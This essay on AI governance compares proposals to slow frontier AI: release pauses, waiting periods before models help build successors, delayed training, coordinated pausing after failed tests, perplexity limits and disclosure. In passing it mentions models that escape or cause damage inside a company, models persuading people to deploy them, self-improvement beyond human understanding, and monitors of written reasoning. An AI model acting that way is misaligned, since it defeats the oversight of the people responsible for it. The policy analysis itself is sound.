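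People worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks will object that early release gives attackers the model too. The post replies that gradual release shows which dangers are real and lets more defenders use the model. It adds that the worst threats may come from technologies that a future superintelligence invents, in which case specific defences against today's attacks matter less than how well society has handled its arrival. It concludes that release looks better by most people's values, unless they care mainly about misuse over the next few weeks or months.

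For hacking, though, weeks and months matter a great deal because defenders need that long to install patches. The post also appeared before OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "critical" and before OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used encryption. I think its advice is a stronger reason to hold back internal research than to hurry a release. The post acknowledges that a model too risky to use or sell may be too risky to train, since someone could steal it or it could persuade people to deploy it.

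A company could adopt either rule on its own, but few are likely to unless their rivals must as well, because they would lose some of the model's help by delaying internal use or part of their lead by releasing first. Neither rule protects stored weights from theft. Under the release-first rule, staff could also spend 100 days using the model for other work, including hacking tests like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

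The post concedes that delaying release could still be a good first step towards slowing development. It asks people who support a delay for that reason to acknowledge it, at least to themselves.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The waiting period would not affect the model's release date. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

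Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* describes the difference as a sign of the pressure to keep up with competitors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these waits would achieve:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
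|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The first milestone slips by roughly one waiting period and the second by nearly two, as expected if the wait recurs as each generation of models helps build the next. These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait through many small upgrades.

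A waiting period works badly alongside a release pause. A 90-day wait cuts the research gap to 10 days if the company releases the model on day 200, but if a pause delays the release to day 380, the gap is 190 days even with the wait.

Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement to wait 14 days. A company would lose far more by waiting three months if its rivals didn't wait too, which is why Amodei wants a law. Staff could still use the model for safety research and ordinary work from the start, so it could still escape or cause damage inside the company.

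### Starting the next training run later

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and Global News reports that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

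The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which research improves AI and improved AI speeds up research. The group compares when dangerous capabilities arrive with and without the delay, under a wide range of assumptions.

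The result is so small mainly because research continues during the six weeks. Researchers can improve their methods, so the January run should start with a better design than the November run would have had. They can also keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning. Lifland thinks the computer model underestimates the delay slightly.

OpenAI's history suggests that a company can achieve a lot without better pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason in writing. But pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so delaying it may matter more now.

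Amodei and Lifland are measuring different benefits. The estimate doesn't count the benefit of security work that stops someone from stealing the weights. Preventing a theft could make the six weeks well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

The cost to Anthropic seems modest so far. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that a stock-index change forced some funds to buy them that day. The delay does not address models that Anthropic has already trained.

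A much longer slowdown could reduce the United States' lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work. If American companies restricted the computing or methods they use for development, they would lose some of this lead, but probably not all of it. If they instead only held back finished models for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the lead might grow.

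That is a serious argument for a release pause over the alternatives, at least for people whose main concern is China. But it relies on an estimate of how much Chinese companies gain from distillation, for which there is little direct evidence.

It's also unclear how much of its lead the United States would be willing to give up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and getting no clear answer. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so China would probably have to agree to it.

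### Stopping when a model fails a test

A company that delays every training run also delays harmless models. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed stopping only when tests find a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their *Coordinated Pausing* was one of the first detailed plans for doing this across several companies. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
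2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
3. The developer or an auditor tells the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, strengthens security against theft, finds out why the model failed and tries to make it safer.
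5. Work resumes when the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

This covers almost everything a release pause leaves out. If the model in the example fails its test on day 100 and the stop lasts 60 days, staff and the public both get the model 60 days late. If staff have already used the model for 50 days when it fails, the gap grows to 160 days, but nobody uses the model for 60 of those days.

All the leading developers would have to agree, and a company could lose months of work because of a rival's model. Participants would also have to keep the weights of frontier models private, so Moonshot would have to change how it does business to take part.

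Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing a test and how similar two models must be for one's failure to pause work on the other. With a release pause, it is also hard to decide which capabilities are dangerous, but a mistake does more harm under Alaga and Schuett's scheme because it could stop work across the industry. A test can also miss a danger, in which case nobody stops work.

Companies later adopted the idea of a conditional stop without most of the coordination. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for a model with "Critical" capability. Each policy binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can easily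 change it, as Anthropic did when it removed its promise to pause.

### A common limit on training

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), his example of a suitable milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

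He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers usually work with its logarithm. For a text of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the log-perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Lower is better, and $e^{-L}$ gives a typical probability for the correct token. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its internal code:

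| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects more new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

A small improvement in prediction can come with a large change in what a model can do. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear in the lowest range, and OpenAI may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The main advantage of a limit over a test for particular dangers is that developers would stop before training the model, even if nobody knew what to test for.

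Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that the lowest range is a projection, not the proposed limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

Pachocki acknowledges that problem and another that is worse for a perplexity limit. Mint's *Explained* quotes him as saying that written reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. A company could therefore stop at the limit and keep improving its models by other means, much as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but has not said which ones or how he would weight them.

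Altman supports the idea and hopes to pursue it through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI have signed the accord. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. No other developer is known to have accepted a limit, and the Chinese companies have not signed the accord.

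A limit would cost developers the income from stronger models but let them sell everything below it, so the public could catch up. It would not remove the capabilities developers already have. OpenAI's models were below 0.8 when their hacking and mathematics skills emerged, so any limit set now would leave those skills in the stockpile.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer thresholds based on how far AI has automated AI research. If a company passed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. A release pause widens the gap, but faster public use of existing models would narrow it. Fist and colleagues aren't sure, however, that the benefits of slowing development would outweigh the harms.

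### Describing a model without releasing it

If the company had to disclose internal capabilities, the public would learn about the model sooner, but the dates when people could use it would stay the same. In the example, the public would know about the model on day 100 and still wait until day 200 to use it. If the company also had to publish when internal use began and the model's score on a common test, outsiders could measure the gap themselves.

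In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz describes Apollo Research's call for companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated. Fist and colleagues want the public to have more of this information too.

Disclosure can also show whether a company has reached one of its own thresholds. After METR examined Anthropic, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the findings with Anthropic's safety policy. Mowshowitz quotes her view that the company appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research.

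A company can disclose such information without anyone's permission, but doing so helps its competitors. Pachocki said OpenAI had worried about this before publishing its perplexity figures, which show that its next internal model is well ahead of GPT-6.2. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

A law could impose the same burden on every company, though it wouldn't guarantee useful reports. Mowshowitz doubts that legislators could write a reporting rule that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for California's SB 53 and a separate safety policy of its own.

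Disclosure leaves the same people in control of the model and does nothing by itself to prevent theft or an accident during internal use. It also conflicts with a strict release pause, which forbids demonstrations. General measurements might be an acceptable exception. Rivals would learn from a log-perplexity of 0.76 that such a model is possible, but nobody would learn from it how to break into a network.
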